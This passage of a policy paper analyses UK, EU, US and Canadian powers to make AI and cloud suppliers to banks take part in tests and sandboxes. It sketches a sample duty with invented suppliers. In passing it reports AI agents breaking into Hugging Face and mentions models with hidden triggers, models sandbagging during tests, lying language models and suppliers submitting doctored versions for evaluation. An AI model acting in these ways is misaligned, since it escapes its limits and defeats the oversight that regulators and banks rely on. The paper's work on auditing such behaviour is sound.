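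In January 2026 the committee called for AI stress tests and demanded that the Treasury designate the main AI and cloud suppliers by the end of the year. The Treasury named four cloud companies in July: Microsoft Ireland Operations, Google Cloud EMEA, Amazon Web Services EMEA and Oracle Corporation UK. Their designations took effect on 13 July, according to HM Treasury's *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers*. On 17 November the Treasury added BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3, according to Wraight's *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties* (2026).

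The November group sells investment software, market data and payment services. Form3, a payments company, runs its services on several cloud providers at once, so testing Form3 also partly tests those providers.

### Whether the regime reaches AI models

None of the nine companies mainly develops AI models. OpenAI and Anthropic are on neither list. The Treasury has met the committee's demand on cloud, but has met its demand on AI only to the extent that the cloud companies also sell AI.

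It is hard to tell from outside how far the regime covers AI models. Microsoft, Google and Amazon rent out large models through their cloud platforms. But the Treasury designates a company, while most of the rules apply only to its *systemic third party services*, those whose failure could threaten the stability of, or confidence in, the financial system. The Treasury tells the company which services these are, but its July announcement does not list them. The announcement describes the four companies as cloud services and technology providers and does not mention AI models. An official who wants to use the regime to test a model should therefore first ask the regulators whether the model is among the company's systemic services.

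The regulators had AI models in mind when they wrote the rules. Their joint supervisory statement, the Bank of England's *Operational resilience* (SS6/24, 2024), gives the example of many firms relying on one AI model from a critical third party. If the model starts to perform badly, the consequences could spread across the financial system.

The regulators can also ask about a model before it becomes systemic. Under the Bank of England's *The Regulators' approach to the oversight of critical third parties* (2024), they may request information about a service that could become systemic because financial firms are adopting it rapidly. The cloud companies' AI services fit that description well. The regulators can request the same information from other members of a designated company's group, which would include Google's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind.

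OpenAI's position is less certain. The Act's definition of a group includes companies in which a member has a "participating interest", which the law presumes when the member holds at least 20% of the shares. Microsoft held about 27% of OpenAI after the restructuring of October 2025. A regulator could therefore argue that it may question OpenAI about what banks rent through Microsoft. Even if that argument succeeded, the regulator could demand only information from OpenAI and could not order it to test anything, because regulators can give orders only to the designated company.

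### From recommendation to designation

A designation usually starts with the regulators, who look first at how many financial firms use a supplier and how important those firms are. They then consider whether the supplier's services support activities essential to the economy or the financial system. They also consider whether customers could switch to another supplier in time, and whether the supplier has direct access to customers' data or other assets. The regulators do not usually recommend designating a company whose services they already supervise for resilience.

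A leading model developer might meet the first criterion before the second if banks all rent the same model but use it only for minor tasks. In March, the Financial Policy Committee found that firms made little use of advanced AI in core decisions, which would have weighed against designation then. In the October survey, outside companies supplied more than half of firms' most important AI systems. That weighs in favour of designation, although it does not show that any one developer is indispensable.

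The Treasury decides whether to designate a supplier. It must first consult the regulators, notify the supplier and give it a chance to respond. HM Treasury's *Critical Third Parties Approach to Designation* (2024) allows about six months for this process, usually including three months for the supplier to make its case. Parliament does not debate or vote on the designation.

A designated company must give the regulators its first self-assessment within three months of designation, and must carry out its first scenario tests and its first exercise with customers within twelve. For the four cloud companies, the first deadline was 13 October 2026 and the second is 13 July 2027.

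If the regulators recommended a model developer to the Treasury today, the Treasury would decide in about June 2027, and the first compulsory test might not take place until June 2028. By then, the developer would probably have replaced the model that worried the regulators, and done so several times. This delay is tolerable for a data centre, which changes slowly, but for a model the regulators would have to test whatever version was in use and order the first test much earlier than the rules normally require.

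### Scenario tests

A designated company must regularly test whether it can keep each systemic service within a limit called the *appropriate maximum tolerable level of disruption*. The regulators expect these tests at least once a year. For example, a cloud company might set a two-hour limit on outages of a service that banks use for payments. It would then have to show that it could restore the service within two hours of an event such as the loss of a data centre.

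The scenario has to be "severe but plausible", and the company must assume that the disruption has already happened, so it cannot pass the test by arguing that its precautions make an outage unlikely. Under SS6/24, the scenarios should cover the loss of an important subcontractor, damage to data, and problems during a major update. It also suggests repeating a scenario in harsher forms, for example during peak use or while false reports about the incident are circulating.

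The company chooses its own scenarios, so it could favor those it can survive. To guard against this, it should show its proposals in advance to the regulators and the financial firms it serves, and it should run any additional scenarios the regulators ask for, by the date they set. It also has to state in its self-assessment which scenarios would push a service past its limit.

These rules can cover wrong answers from a model, although they were not designed for them. The definition of disruption includes a service "not performing as intended as a whole or in part", which covers a model that keeps running but underestimates how many borrowers will default. The faulty-update test described earlier would therefore be a legitimate scenario.

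A limit on model errors would be much harder to set than a limit on outages. Everyone can agree when a service has been down for two hours. Any model makes some errors, so the limit would have to be an error rate for a particular task, and the supplier does not know which of the model's answers to the bank were wrong. The bank and the supplier would have to set this rate together, and six banks that use the model for different things might need six limits.

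Suppliers could also dispute whether a scenario is plausible. Under SS6/24, plausibility depends on whether the scenario is consistent with past events, although a company may extrapolate from them. This standard suits power cuts and ransomware, which have long histories. But a supplier could object that no bank has suffered from six trading agents misreading the same announcement. The regulators would have to answer that the scenario extends known trends, and they should keep a record of AI incidents and near misses to support that answer.

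### Exercises with client firms

The second compulsory test is closer to a sandbox because it includes the supplier's customers. Every critical third party must have an *incident management playbook*, which sets out how it would deal with a serious incident and help the firms affected. At least every two years, it must test the playbook in a simulated incident with a representative sample of the financial firms that use its systemic services.

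In an exercise of this kind, a cloud company might announce that it has lost a service. The banks would then judge how quickly it told them, whether the information was useful, and whether one team contradicted another. A pass mark is optional. Afterwards, the company collects the banks' comments, reports to the regulators, and has up to six months to update them on its improvements.

The regulators' rules oblige the supplier to take part, but not the banks, although SS6/24 points out that joining is in banks' interest and that the exercise needs a "critical mass" of them to work. In AI Live Testing, by contrast, the bank volunteers and the supplier may stay away. A supplier could in theory be required to take part in an exercise that too few of its customers join. In practice, supervisors have plenty of ways to encourage banks to join, but the lack of an obligation matters for a systemic-risk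 cohort, because its results depend on which banks take part.

An exercise about communication can show that six banks all received a warning within twenty minutes. Unlike the faulty-update test, it does not show how long they would have taken to notice the fault without the warning. To test this, the regulators could ask for a scenario in which the supplier stays silent at first.

Critical third parties may also take part in industry-wide tests that financial firms organise, though SS6/24 does not require them to. If a supplier takes part, it should give the regulators the results on request and should not sign a confidentiality agreement that would prevent this.

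### What a designated supplier has to disclose

The regulators can demand any information they reasonably need to oversee the company. They can commission a report from an outside expert, called a *skilled person*, or appoint investigators if they suspect a breach. They can also enter premises with a warrant. The power to use a skilled person could be valuable for AI, because the regulators could appoint a specialist tester to examine the supplier's systems without first negotiating access.

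They are right not to rely on certificates. A certificate can confirm that a supplier has a disaster recovery policy and tests it regularly, but SS6/24 notes that it may show little about how rigorous those tests are or how the supplier would cope with a particular disruption.

The supplier must also send the firms that use its systemic services the results of its compulsory tests, a version of its annual self-assessment, and the level of disruption it considers tolerable. It must report serious incidents to the regulators and the affected firms, with an initial report followed by updates as it learns more. The supplier may redact sensitive material, but the regulators expect it to be open by default.

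If a bank's chatbot ran on a systemic service, the rules would therefore give the bank some of what it now has to negotiate for. The bank also wants to know what data the supplier trained a model on and how often the model makes mistakes that fall short of a serious incident, but the rules contain no general right to this information.

### What happens if a British supplier refuses

The strongest British power is in section 312N, which lets a regulator direct a critical third party to "do anything specified in the direction", or to refrain from anything, if this seems necessary or expedient for one of its objectives. The Bank of England's document on the regulators' approach says that they may use formal powers early, not only as a last resort.

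The supplier gets written reasons for a direction and can challenge it before the Upper Tribunal, which is independent of the regulators. A direction normally takes effect only once the time for a challenge has passed or the challenge is over. The regulator can make it take effect immediately or on a fixed date only if it reasonably considers this necessary. A supplier with good lawyers could therefore delay a useful but non-urgent test, perhaps until the model was no longer on sale.

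If the supplier disobeys, the regulator can state this publicly. It can also stop the supplier from serving financial firms, stop those firms from using its services, or attach conditions to the services. The chapter does not provide for fines.

The Treasury designates a company because losing its services could threaten the financial system, but a regulator may ban those services only if it is satisfied that the ban will not threaten that system. The main penalty is therefore hardest to use against the most essential suppliers. Both Amazon and the Bank know that a ban on Amazon's cloud services would do more damage than almost any test could prevent.

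The regulators can avoid part of the problem with a narrower order, which would leave existing services alone but forbid the supplier to sign new contracts with banks, or to sell them its newest model, until it had completed the test. Banks would keep the services they already relied on, and the supplier would lose sales each week it delayed. The law allows this because a notice can treat services and customers differently from one another.

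A direction can also make the supplier immune from claims for damages over what it does to comply, if the regulator gives the direction to resolve or reduce a threat to financial stability and says so. A supplier asked to plant a fault in its own model would want that immunity in case the fault spread beyond the test. But if a customer then lost money, somebody else, probably the bank, would have to bear the loss. The regulator and the banks should agree who would pay before the test begins.

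### EU oversight of critical suppliers

The EU's equivalent is the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), Regulation (EU) 2022/2554, which has applied since January 2025. Two separate parts of it affect suppliers, though officials often treat them as one. The first puts the most important suppliers under direct oversight. The second requires some banks to undergo simulated attacks, which can involve suppliers of any size.

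Under Article 31, the EU's three financial supervisory authorities designate critical suppliers of technology services. They consider how a large failure at the supplier would affect the financial system, how important its customers are, how much those customers rely on it for important functions, and how easily they could replace it. They named the first suppliers on 18 November 2025, according to Harneys' *ESAs designate critical ICT third-party providers under DORA* (2025). Reuters' *Amazon, Google named by EU among 'critical' tech providers for finance industry* (2025) reported that there were 19, including Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft. The list also included IBM, Bloomberg, the London Stock Exchange Group, Orange and Tata Consultancy Services. As in Britain, none of the designated suppliers mainly develops AI models.

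The authorities started with financial firms' registers of their technology contracts, according to National Technology News' *AWS, Google, Microsoft and others considered 'critical' tech providers to financial sector*. Article 28(3) requires every firm to keep one. An authority could also start from these registers to assemble a systemic-risk cohort, although an entry for a cloud contract may not show which model the bank runs on it.

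One of the three authorities acts as *lead overseer* for each critical supplier. Under Article 35, it can demand information, investigate and inspect, and ask for reports on what the supplier has done about the overseer's recommendations. If the supplier has not complied after at least 30 days, the overseer can impose a daily penalty of up to 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover, for up to six months. For a company with an annual turnover of €100 billion, the maximum is about €2.7 million a day, or €500 million in total.

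The penalty does not apply when a supplier rejects the overseer's recommendations. Under Article 42, the supplier has 60 days to say that it will follow them or explain why it won't. If it ignores them, national supervisors can, as a last resort, tell financial firms to suspend or end their use of the service. The EU can therefore punish a supplier heavily for withholding information, but can only advise it to run a particular test. British regulators, by contrast, can order the test but cannot fine the supplier for refusing.

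### Simulated attacks on several banks at once

DORA's second part comes closest in current law to compulsory joint testing. Article 26 requires larger financial firms to undergo *threat-led penetration testing* at least every three years. National authorities select the firms by their importance and risk, and can change the interval. Each firm hires skilled attackers, who try to break into its live systems using the methods of real criminals or hostile states. Only a few people at the firm know about the test, and the attacking phase lasts at least twelve weeks.

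Four provisions determine what the supplier has to do.

- *Article 26(2)* makes the firm identify the systems behind its critical or important functions, including any that it has outsourced. The authority approves the exact scope of the test.
- *Article 26(3)* applies when the scope includes a supplier. The financial firm must take the measures needed to ensure that the supplier takes part, and it remains fully responsible for complying with DORA.
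- *Article 30(3)(d)* requires the firm's contract for such a function to oblige the supplier to "participate and fully cooperate" in the test.
- *Article 26(4)* allows a pooled test of one supplier on behalf of several financial firms.

DORA compels suppliers indirectly, by forbidding a bank to buy an important service unless the contract requires the supplier to take part in tests. A supplier that refuses to sign cannot lawfully provide that service, and one that signs but then refuses to take part is in breach of contract. The bank's supervisor will take up the matter with the bank. No one has to designate the supplier as critical to Europe first, so even a small AI company can be required to take part.

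Pooled testing, however, is voluntary. When a test for one bank could reasonably be expected to harm the supplier's customers outside finance, or the confidentiality of their data, the bank and the supplier may agree in writing that the supplier will hire the testers itself. One financial firm directs the test, which counts for all the firms that take part.

Suppliers have good reason to agree to a pooled test. Suppose six banks use the same service and each must test it with a simulated attack once every three years. Separate tests would put the supplier under attack for at least 72 weeks out of 156, while a pooled test could take as few as 12. It would also be safer for the supplier to let one group of testers into its systems than six. The banks would share the cost and learn about the same weaknesses.

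The precedent has limits for AI. A penetration test could show whether an attacker can trick a bank's chatbot into revealing another customer's balance, or can get from the chatbot into the payments system. It would not show whether the model misstates fees or misjudges borrowers in normal use. It also tests the defences of each bank and the supplier, but not what would happen in the market if six banks failed together.

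DORA's method could still be applied to other kinds of test. A law could require banks to include a clause in every contract for an important AI system that obliges the supplier to cooperate in tests of faulty updates as well as attacks. It could also let the supplier meet this obligation to all its customers with one pooled test. Banks would not each have to negotiate the clause with a much larger company, because the supplier would know that none of its competitors could offer a contract without it.

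### Examination in the United States, and opinion in Canada

Under section 7(c) of the US Bank Service Company Act of 1962, when a bank pays another company to perform certain services, the bank's federal regulator can examine that work as if the bank were doing it on its own premises. No one has to designate the supplier first. The bank must notify its regulator within 30 days of making the contract or of the service starting, whichever comes first.

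Congress described the services in the language of its time: sorting cheques, calculating interest, sending out statements, and other "clerical, bookkeeping, accounting, statistical, or similar functions". A model that scores loan applications fits easily under statistical functions. A chatbot that answers customers probably counts as clerical, but a supplier could dispute that. The case for covering a general-purpose model that the bank's software company rents from another company would be weaker still.

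Regulators cannot examine every company that serves a bank, so they concentrate on the largest and riskiest. In April 2019 Federal Reserve examiners visited an Amazon Web Services office in Virginia, according to The Wall Street Journal. Amazon let them read some documents on its own laptops but did not let them take anything away. Even when regulators have a legal right to examine a supplier, they may still have to negotiate many of the terms after they arrive.

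An examination is also different from a test. Examiners read records, interview staff and judge whether controls are adequate. They can ask what happened when the supplier last lost a data centre, but the Act does not set out a programme of exercises or require suppliers to join one with their customers. The regulators can issue rules and orders to carry out the Act, and might try to use that power to create such a programme. A supplier would probably challenge it, arguing that the right to examine existing work does not allow regulators to commission new work.

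Penalties for suppliers are also uncertain. The regulator has strong powers over the bank and can press it to find another supplier. Its powers over an ordinary contractor are narrower, because US banking law generally requires proof that the contractor knowingly or recklessly took part in a breach or unsafe practice that harmed the bank or was likely to. The Act does not cover suppliers to insurers or non-bank lenders, even if they supply the same model that a bank uses.

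In Canada, supervisors reach AI suppliers mainly through the contracts of the banks and insurers they supervise. At a Canadian workshop on AI in finance in October 2025, 52% of participants favoured legislation on AI suppliers, and 44% favoured common testing and certification. These figures reflect only the views of workshop participants, not those of the industry or the public, but they suggest that many people who work on the problem are dissatisfied with a contract-based system. Legislation on suppliers could range from a duty to publish a summary of training data to a licensing requirement, so the 52% cannot be counted as support for compulsory sandboxes.

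### Whether any of these powers could compel attendance at a sandbox

A resilience test checks whether a supplier can keep its service running or restore it, while a sandbox trial shows how a product behaves in use. The difference is clear for the bank's chatbot but much less clear for a systemic-risk cohort, because its members would be testing for failures that resilience law already covers.

The British regulators could therefore run part of such a cohort under the existing rules. A supplier outage would be an ordinary scenario test, observed by more banks than usual. The faulty update fits the definition of disruption, though the exercise would be more ambitious than anything SS6/24 describes. The regulators could request either scenario and, if the supplier refused, direct it to take part. They could also require the banks to take part, under separate powers.

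A trial of one bank's chatbot is harder to justify. The rules on scenario tests would not help, because the chatbot's ordinary rate of wrong answers is not a disruption. Section 312N might help, because it refers to anything that advances a regulator's objectives, and the FCA's objectives include protecting consumers. Unlike the regulators' power to make rules, section 312N is not expressly limited to the supplier's services to financial firms. Read literally, it would allow the FCA to order Microsoft to send engineers to a six-month trial.

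A tribunal would probably read it less literally. The section belongs to a chapter about threats to the financial system, and the Treasury has said that oversight applies only to systemic services and not to companies' wider operations. The FCA would struggle to show that a mistake about overdraft fees at one bank met that description. It would have a much better case if the same mistake appeared at most large banks.

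The regulators might get the supplier to attend without an order. A rule requires critical third parties to deal with them openly and cooperatively, and it covers all their services to financial firms, not only the systemic ones. Declining a sandbox invitation would not necessarily break that rule, but few companies would want to risk a dispute over this with a regulator that reviews them every year.

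Neither the EU nor the United States has a general power to require AI suppliers to take part in sandbox tests. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) can bring a supplier into a simulated attack and lets lead overseers demand documents, but it cannot require a supplier to join a sandbox. In the United States, the Bank Service Company Act lets regulators inspect what a supplier does for a bank, but it does not let them make the supplier join an experiment. Article 92 of the EU's AI Act lets the Commission evaluate general-purpose models, so it covers developers that financial law does not. However, it only gives the Commission access to a model and does not require the developer to work with the banks that use it.

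The main obstacle in Britain is the list of designated companies, not the wording of the Act. The regulators can give directions to nine suppliers, which do not include the firms whose models they would most want to test. If the Treasury designated a model developer, the regulators could give it a direction the next day, without waiting for the first annual test. Until the Treasury does so, they could order a cloud company to help test a model that it rents out but did not build, but the company's engineers might know little more about the model's faults than the bank's engineers do.

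## Drafting a duty to take part

Parliament could legally require AI suppliers to take part in tests, whether or not the Treasury has designated them as critical third parties. The drafter would first have to decide which suppliers the law covers, because a duty that suits three cloud companies may be unworkable for fifty software firms.

### Which suppliers the duty covers

A minister could name the suppliers one by one, as the Treasury does now, and consider things that no formula measures well. But naming takes months, and suppliers can spend those months lobbying to stay off the list.

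A market-share threshold is faster and more predictable. For example, the law could cover any supplier whose model supports at least 20% of the country's payments. The authority would have to calculate the shares, because a supplier rarely knows how many payments its customers handle. The authority will have better data once financial firms start reporting their material third-party arrangements to the regulators, which they must do from 18 March 2027, according to Forvis Mazars' *FCA new rules for reporting operational incidents and third parties*. The Bank of England has made similar rules for the payment and clearing systems it supervises.

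The threshold should measure how much of an essential service depends on the model, not how many contracts the supplier has. It must also count sales through other companies. Otherwise a developer could avoid the duty by selling only through a cloud company, and the banks' reports might name only the cloud company.

Any threshold will include some suppliers that pose little risk and miss some that pose a lot. Brundage and colleagues suggest that regulators with technical knowledge could grant exemptions quickly. It is probably best to set an automatic threshold and let a minister add or exempt suppliers, provided the minister publishes the reasons. To stop suppliers from moving in and out of the duty every few months, the law could keep them covered until their share had stayed below 15% for a year.

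### What triggers a test

An annual test is easy to plan, but a model can change a great deal in a year. Some AI laws already use a yearly cycle. Illinois's SB 315, for example, requires large frontier developers to hire an outside auditor every year to check their compliance with the law, according to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026).

In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) tested four models in September 2025 by asking them whether to invest in start-ups whose founders differed only in name and university. A year later, the suppliers had retired two of the models and withdrawn another from the access route the study used. The fourth was still on sale under the same name, but its preference for founders from elite universities had shrunk by about a fifth. In their documents, suppliers promised between zero and six months' notice of such changes, and in both cases Facchini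 could check, the supplier missed its own notice period. The study shows that a test result can go out of date without the customer knowing, but it covers only one kind of decision, so it does not show how fast a bank's chatbot would change.

The law should therefore require a test when a supplier crosses the threshold, replaces its model, or has a serious incident. It cannot require a full test after every small update, because there would be too many tests. Brundage and colleagues would check more often what changes faster, with periodic reviews of a company's management, a review of each major release, and automatic monitoring of the model's behaviour.

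The supplier knows about an update first and may prefer to call it minor. Facchini recommends that every answer from a model include a record of the version that produced it. The authority could then detect a version change without relying on the supplier to announce it.

### How much access the supplier must give

A duty to "cooperate" leaves too much to negotiation. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, three outside researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices investigating. According to *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026), the researchers could examine only seven questions agreed in advance and could not query the main model involved. OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from their report.

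The law should instead list the kinds of access that the authority can demand.

| Access | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Faults the supplier already knows about, and uses it advises against | Faults that nobody has looked for |
| Queries to the model | How often it gets the authority's own questions wrong | Rare faults, and behaviour that only a hidden trigger sets off |
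| Logs and notice of updates | Which version gave a wrong answer, and what changed before the errors began | Why the change caused the errors |
| Internal access for independent testers | Abilities that the model does not show in its answers, and signs that it is holding back during a test | How deployers and their customers use the model |

If the bank's chatbot started to misstate a fee in its seventh week, queries would show how often it did so and logs would show whether the supplier had changed the model that week, without anyone needing to inspect the model's internals.

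Tests for dangerous abilities need more access to the model. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides access into three levels. With *black-box* access, testers ask questions and read the answers, sometimes using a version without safeguards. With *grey-box* access, they can also retrain the model on their own examples and see the probability it gave each possible next word. These probabilities let testers make more precise estimates from fewer questions, but they could also help someone work out the model's size and design. With *white-box* access, testers can see and alter the model's internal calculations. In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluators who had tried this on a closed commercial model.

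Deeper access does not always produce a better test. Goyal and colleagues trained small neural networks to act as auditors, then varied their level of access, number of questions and computing power. Extra questions and computing power helped more than deeper access in measuring unequal treatment of two groups. Access to the model's internal calculations was decisive in detecting a developer that passed off the answer to one question as the answer to another. Access to one internal layer gave most of the benefit in detecting lies by four large language models. The first two experiments used small, specially built models, so their results may not hold for commercial ones.

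Goyal and colleagues conclude that an auditor can sometimes make up for limited access with more data or computing power. Charnock and colleagues are more doubtful, because a hidden trigger may be very hard to find from outside, however many questions testers ask. Both can be right because they consider different faults. The law should therefore make the authority state the question it wants to answer and start with the least intrusive access that could answer it. If that failed, the authority could demand deeper access but would have to give written reasons.

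Testers also need enough time. Under the EU's Code of Practice, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations of the most capable models. Charnock and colleagues report that outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week.

A supplier can give evaluators deep access while keeping the model on its own servers. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes solid academic agreement that secure facilities can make deeper access possible, but also finds that companies have not yet built all that is technically feasible. Until they do, a legal right to white-box access may have little practical effect. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* discusses evaluators who would work at the developer's offices, or remotely with much the same access as staff. This arrangement makes sense for investigating how a developer controls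 its most dangerous models, but would be excessive for investigating a mistake about fees.

### Who sees the results

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) finds little agreement on how outside assessors should disclose their results or what anyone should do about them. If the law does not address these questions, the supplier's confidentiality agreement will probably govern both.

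The authority should receive the full report, and the authority rather than the supplier should decide what to remove before anyone else reads it. Deployers need less detail, but they need it quickly. They need to know which version failed, on which task, how often, and what to do until the supplier repairs it. Every deployer of the model should get this information, including those that did not take part. The public could get a summary after the repair, but the law should set a deadline for it, because a supplier could otherwise delay the summary by not finishing the repair.

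Foreign authorities may also want the results, and sharing them could spare the supplier a second test. British regulators have an agreement with the EU's financial supervisory authorities to share information about critical third parties, as CMS's *FCA/BoE/PRA/EBA/EIOPA/ESMA* (2026) reports. The regulators would need a separate arrangement to cover a model developer that neither side has designated as critical.

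### Who pays

Brundage and colleagues estimate, with great uncertainty, that a limited audit of one advanced AI system over a few weeks or months would cost $300,000 to $600,000. A broader audit over several months might cost $1 million or more, and continuous auditing with deep access might cost several million dollars a year. A test of one planted fault should cost less than a full audit, but these estimates are high enough that a drafter cannot leave payment until later.

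Brundage and colleagues list several alternatives to having the supplier pay its own tester, including payment by insurers, a fund run by the regulator, and a levy on the industry. They do not recommend one, because there is little evidence on how well any of them works. A levy would suit a compulsory test because the authority could choose the tester and the supplier could not threaten to take its business elsewhere.

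British regulators are considering a similar question. On 24 November 2026 the Bank of England, the PRA and the FCA asked how they should recover the cost of overseeing critical third parties, according to Financial News' *Regulators seek views on how to recover cost of overseeing cloud providers* (2026). Responses are due by 19 January 2027. The discussion is a chapter of the FCA's consultation on its fees for 2027/28. It covers the principles for charging, the *tariff base* (the measure that determines each company's share), the fee model and the method of calculation, but not how much to charge.

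The regulators have also asked designated companies, and others that think they are likely to be designated, for data on their income from systemic services. This suggests that the regulators are considering fees based on income. Suppose, for illustration, that oversight costs £9 million a year and nine companies together earn £3 billion from systemic services. A flat fee would charge each company £1 million. If fees were proportional to income, a company that earned £900 million would pay £2.7 million and one that earned £15 million would pay £45,000. The flat fee would take almost 7% of the smaller company's income from systemic services.

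Income also has problems as a measure. A cloud company that includes an AI model free with its other services may report almost no income from it. An income measure would give suppliers another reason to argue that a service is not systemic.

The FCA's *CP25/33* (2025) explains that the FCA consults on fee policy each November, makes any rule changes in March and consults on cost recovery in the spring. The paper's chapter on critical third parties is for discussion, so the regulators will probably have to consult again on detailed rules. Financial News notes that, when the regulators consulted on the regime, suppliers wanted to limit the cost of compliance and financial firms wanted more accountability and information. They are likely to disagree over fees in the same way. *CP25/33* concerns oversight, not sandboxes, but the same levy could pay for tests under a new duty.

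### What happens after a refusal

A fixed fine of £1 million would mean little to a large cloud company but could ruin a small developer, so fines should depend on turnover. Suppliers should be fined only for refusing to take part, because fining them for bad results would give them more reason to hide faults.

The heaviest penalty should be for deception. A supplier could send a specially prepared version for testing that performs better than the one on sale. Goyal and colleagues' experiment with substituted answers suggests that this would be hard to detect from questions and answers alone.

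The authority can also respond without a court case. Brundage and colleagues argue that when a company refuses access without a good reason, auditors should draw an adverse inference, as financial auditors do. An authority could announce that it could not rule out a particular fault and tell banks to plan as though the model had it. This would work even against a foreign supplier that ignored a fine, if the authority had a genuine reason to suspect the fault.

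### Three weaker alternatives

Regulators could require deployers to put the duty in their contracts with suppliers, as the EU does for simulated attacks. British financial firms already have to carry out due diligence and contingency planning for their suppliers, as International Adviser's *UK watchdogs to oversee tech providers operating in UK financial services* notes, so this would extend a familiar task. Standard terms would help small firms most. The AI Act encourages the AI Office to draft voluntary model terms for contracts between suppliers and the companies that build on their products, but *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) reports that these have not yet appeared. The paper suggests model clauses for public procurement as a reference in the meantime.

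Contracts work less well in a long supply chain. When a bank buys from a software company that rents a model from a cloud company, the model's developer has to cooperate only if every contract in between passes on the obligation. Each bank also has to enforce its own contract against a supplier it may be unable to replace.

A "take part or explain why not" rule would let a supplier refuse a test if it published its reasons. British listed companies follow their corporate governance code on a similar basis. The rule is inexpensive and lets a supplier object to a badly designed test, but a supplier that fears a bad result can claim that the test costs too much. The authority could check this by offering to pay. If the supplier still refused, its customers would know that cost was not the reason.

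The third possibility is to begin with voluntary tests and make them compulsory later, as Hassabis proposes for frontier models. The authority could correct its mistakes while suppliers were still free to leave. But if compulsion starts only once the tests have "proved themselves", suppliers gain by insisting that the tests have not. The law should therefore set a date or an easily checked condition. For example, the duty could begin after 18 months unless suppliers that together support 80% of the relevant service have completed a test by then.

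### A sample duty for three invented suppliers

The following draft is an illustration. No government has proposed it, and the companies and figures are invented.

1. *Coverage.* The duty covers a company that supplies or hosts an AI model under contract if at least 20% of UK transactions in an essential service depend on that model. Sales through other companies count. A minister may add or exempt a company and must publish the reasons.
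2. *Trigger.* The company takes part in a test within six months of reaching the threshold, after it replaces the model, and after a serious incident.
3. *Access.* It provides documents, queries, logs, 30 days' notice of changes other than urgent repairs, and a fixed version for the length of the test. The authority may demand internal access if it explains in writing why nothing less would answer its question.
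4. *Results.* The authority gets the full report, every deployer gets a warning of any serious fault, and the public gets a summary within six months, without details that would help an attacker.
5. *Payment.* Covered companies pay for the test in proportion to their income from the model tested.
6. *Penalty.* A company that refuses pays 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover for each day of delay, for up to six months. After that, it may not sign new contracts with financial firms.

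Tessel develops a model and sells it only through Harrow, a large cloud company. Banks that handle 45% of UK payments use the model to check for fraud. Pipit, a company with 40 employees, sells its own fraud detection software to banks that handle another 12%.

| Supplier | Covered? | What it must supply |
|---|---|---|
| Harrow | Yes, because it hosts Tessel's model | Logs, notice of changes to its servers and filters, and engineers for an outage test |
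| Tessel | Yes, because sales through Harrow count | A list of known faults, a fixed version, and an altered version for the faulty-update test |
| Pipit | No, because its share is below 20% | Nothing, unless a minister adds it |

Both Harrow and Tessel have to take part. Facchini points out that a supplier can change a model's behaviour by altering the servers, safety filters or default settings, even if the underlying model stays the same. If Harrow changed a filter, Tessel might not know why the fraud checks had worsened.

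The payment rule also greatly affects how much each company pays. Banks pay £50 million a year for Tessel's model, of which Harrow keeps £20 million and Tessel gets £30 million. Split in the same proportion, a £1 million test would cost Harrow £400,000 and Tessel £600,000. If the levy instead counted all income from British financial firms, and Harrow kept £900 million a year from them, Harrow would pay about £970,000 to test a model it did not build.

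If Tessel had a worldwide turnover of £2 billion and refused the test, its fine would be about £55,000 a day. After six months it would have paid about £10 million, a third of its annual income from British banks. That is probably enough to make it cooperate, although it might instead stop selling to British banks, which bring in only 1.5% of its turnover.

Pipit could pass the threshold by winning one more large bank. It would then have to lend engineers to a test, though it has far fewer to spare than Tessel. Exempting small companies would still be a mistake, because a failure at Pipit would stop as many fraud checks as a failure at a bigger supplier with the same share. The authority could instead help small companies by allowing them more time and providing the test environment.

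### Openly downloadable models

Suppose Pipit built its product by adapting a model that anyone can download for free, and three competitors, each with 11% of payments, adapted the same one. Together, the four companies would check 45% of UK payments with versions of one model, the same share as Tessel, but the sample duty would cover none of them.

It would not cover the model's publisher either, because the publisher has no contract with the model's users. Parliament could remove that condition, but the publisher may be in another country, does not know who has downloaded the model, and cannot repair or withdraw the copies. The publisher could still explain how it trained the model and which faults it knew about. Publishers may not volunteer this information. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues described developers of downloadable models, such as Meta and Mistral, as less consistent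 than some competitors in working with outside assessors.

The authority needs the publisher's help less than it needs Tessel's, because it can download the model and give independent testers full internal access without asking anyone. A copy that a company runs itself also stays the same until the company changes it, so Facchini excludes such models from the problem of expiring audits. But the authority lacks a list of who uses the model and how they have adapted it.

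A better draft would therefore require financial firms to report the underlying model as well as the company that sold them the product. It would add together the shares of all suppliers that use the same downloadable model. Pipit and its three competitors would then reach the threshold as a group. They could share one test of the original model and take shorter tests of their own changes to it.

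Even this would not bind people who download a model to attack a bank. The Bank of England's *Financial Policy Committee Record* (2026) warns that downloadable models could be cheaper to run than proprietary ones and have safeguards that are easier to remove, making them more useful to malicious actors. The authority would therefore have to test the banks' defences instead, using the same model.

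## Judging whether a sandbox worked

Requiring suppliers to take part would use their money and their engineers' time, so Parliament would want to know whether sandboxes work. The answer depends on the aim, because a programme can bring products to market faster without making them safer, or teach a regulator a great deal without improving any rule.

| Aim | What success would mean | A measurement that would show it |
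|---|---|---|
| Safer products | Customers suffer less harm than they would have without the trial | Serious errors per 10,000 cases after launch, compared with similar products that did not go through the sandbox |
| Quicker market entry | Sound products reach customers sooner | Months from application to launch, for admitted firms and similar rejected ones |
| Better rules | The authority clarifies or changes rules because of what it learned | The share of legal questions from trials that led to guidance, an amendment or a reasoned decision to change nothing |
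| Less systemic risk | Firms notice shared failures sooner and cope with them better | The time a group of firms takes to find a planted fault, in a first exercise and in a later one |

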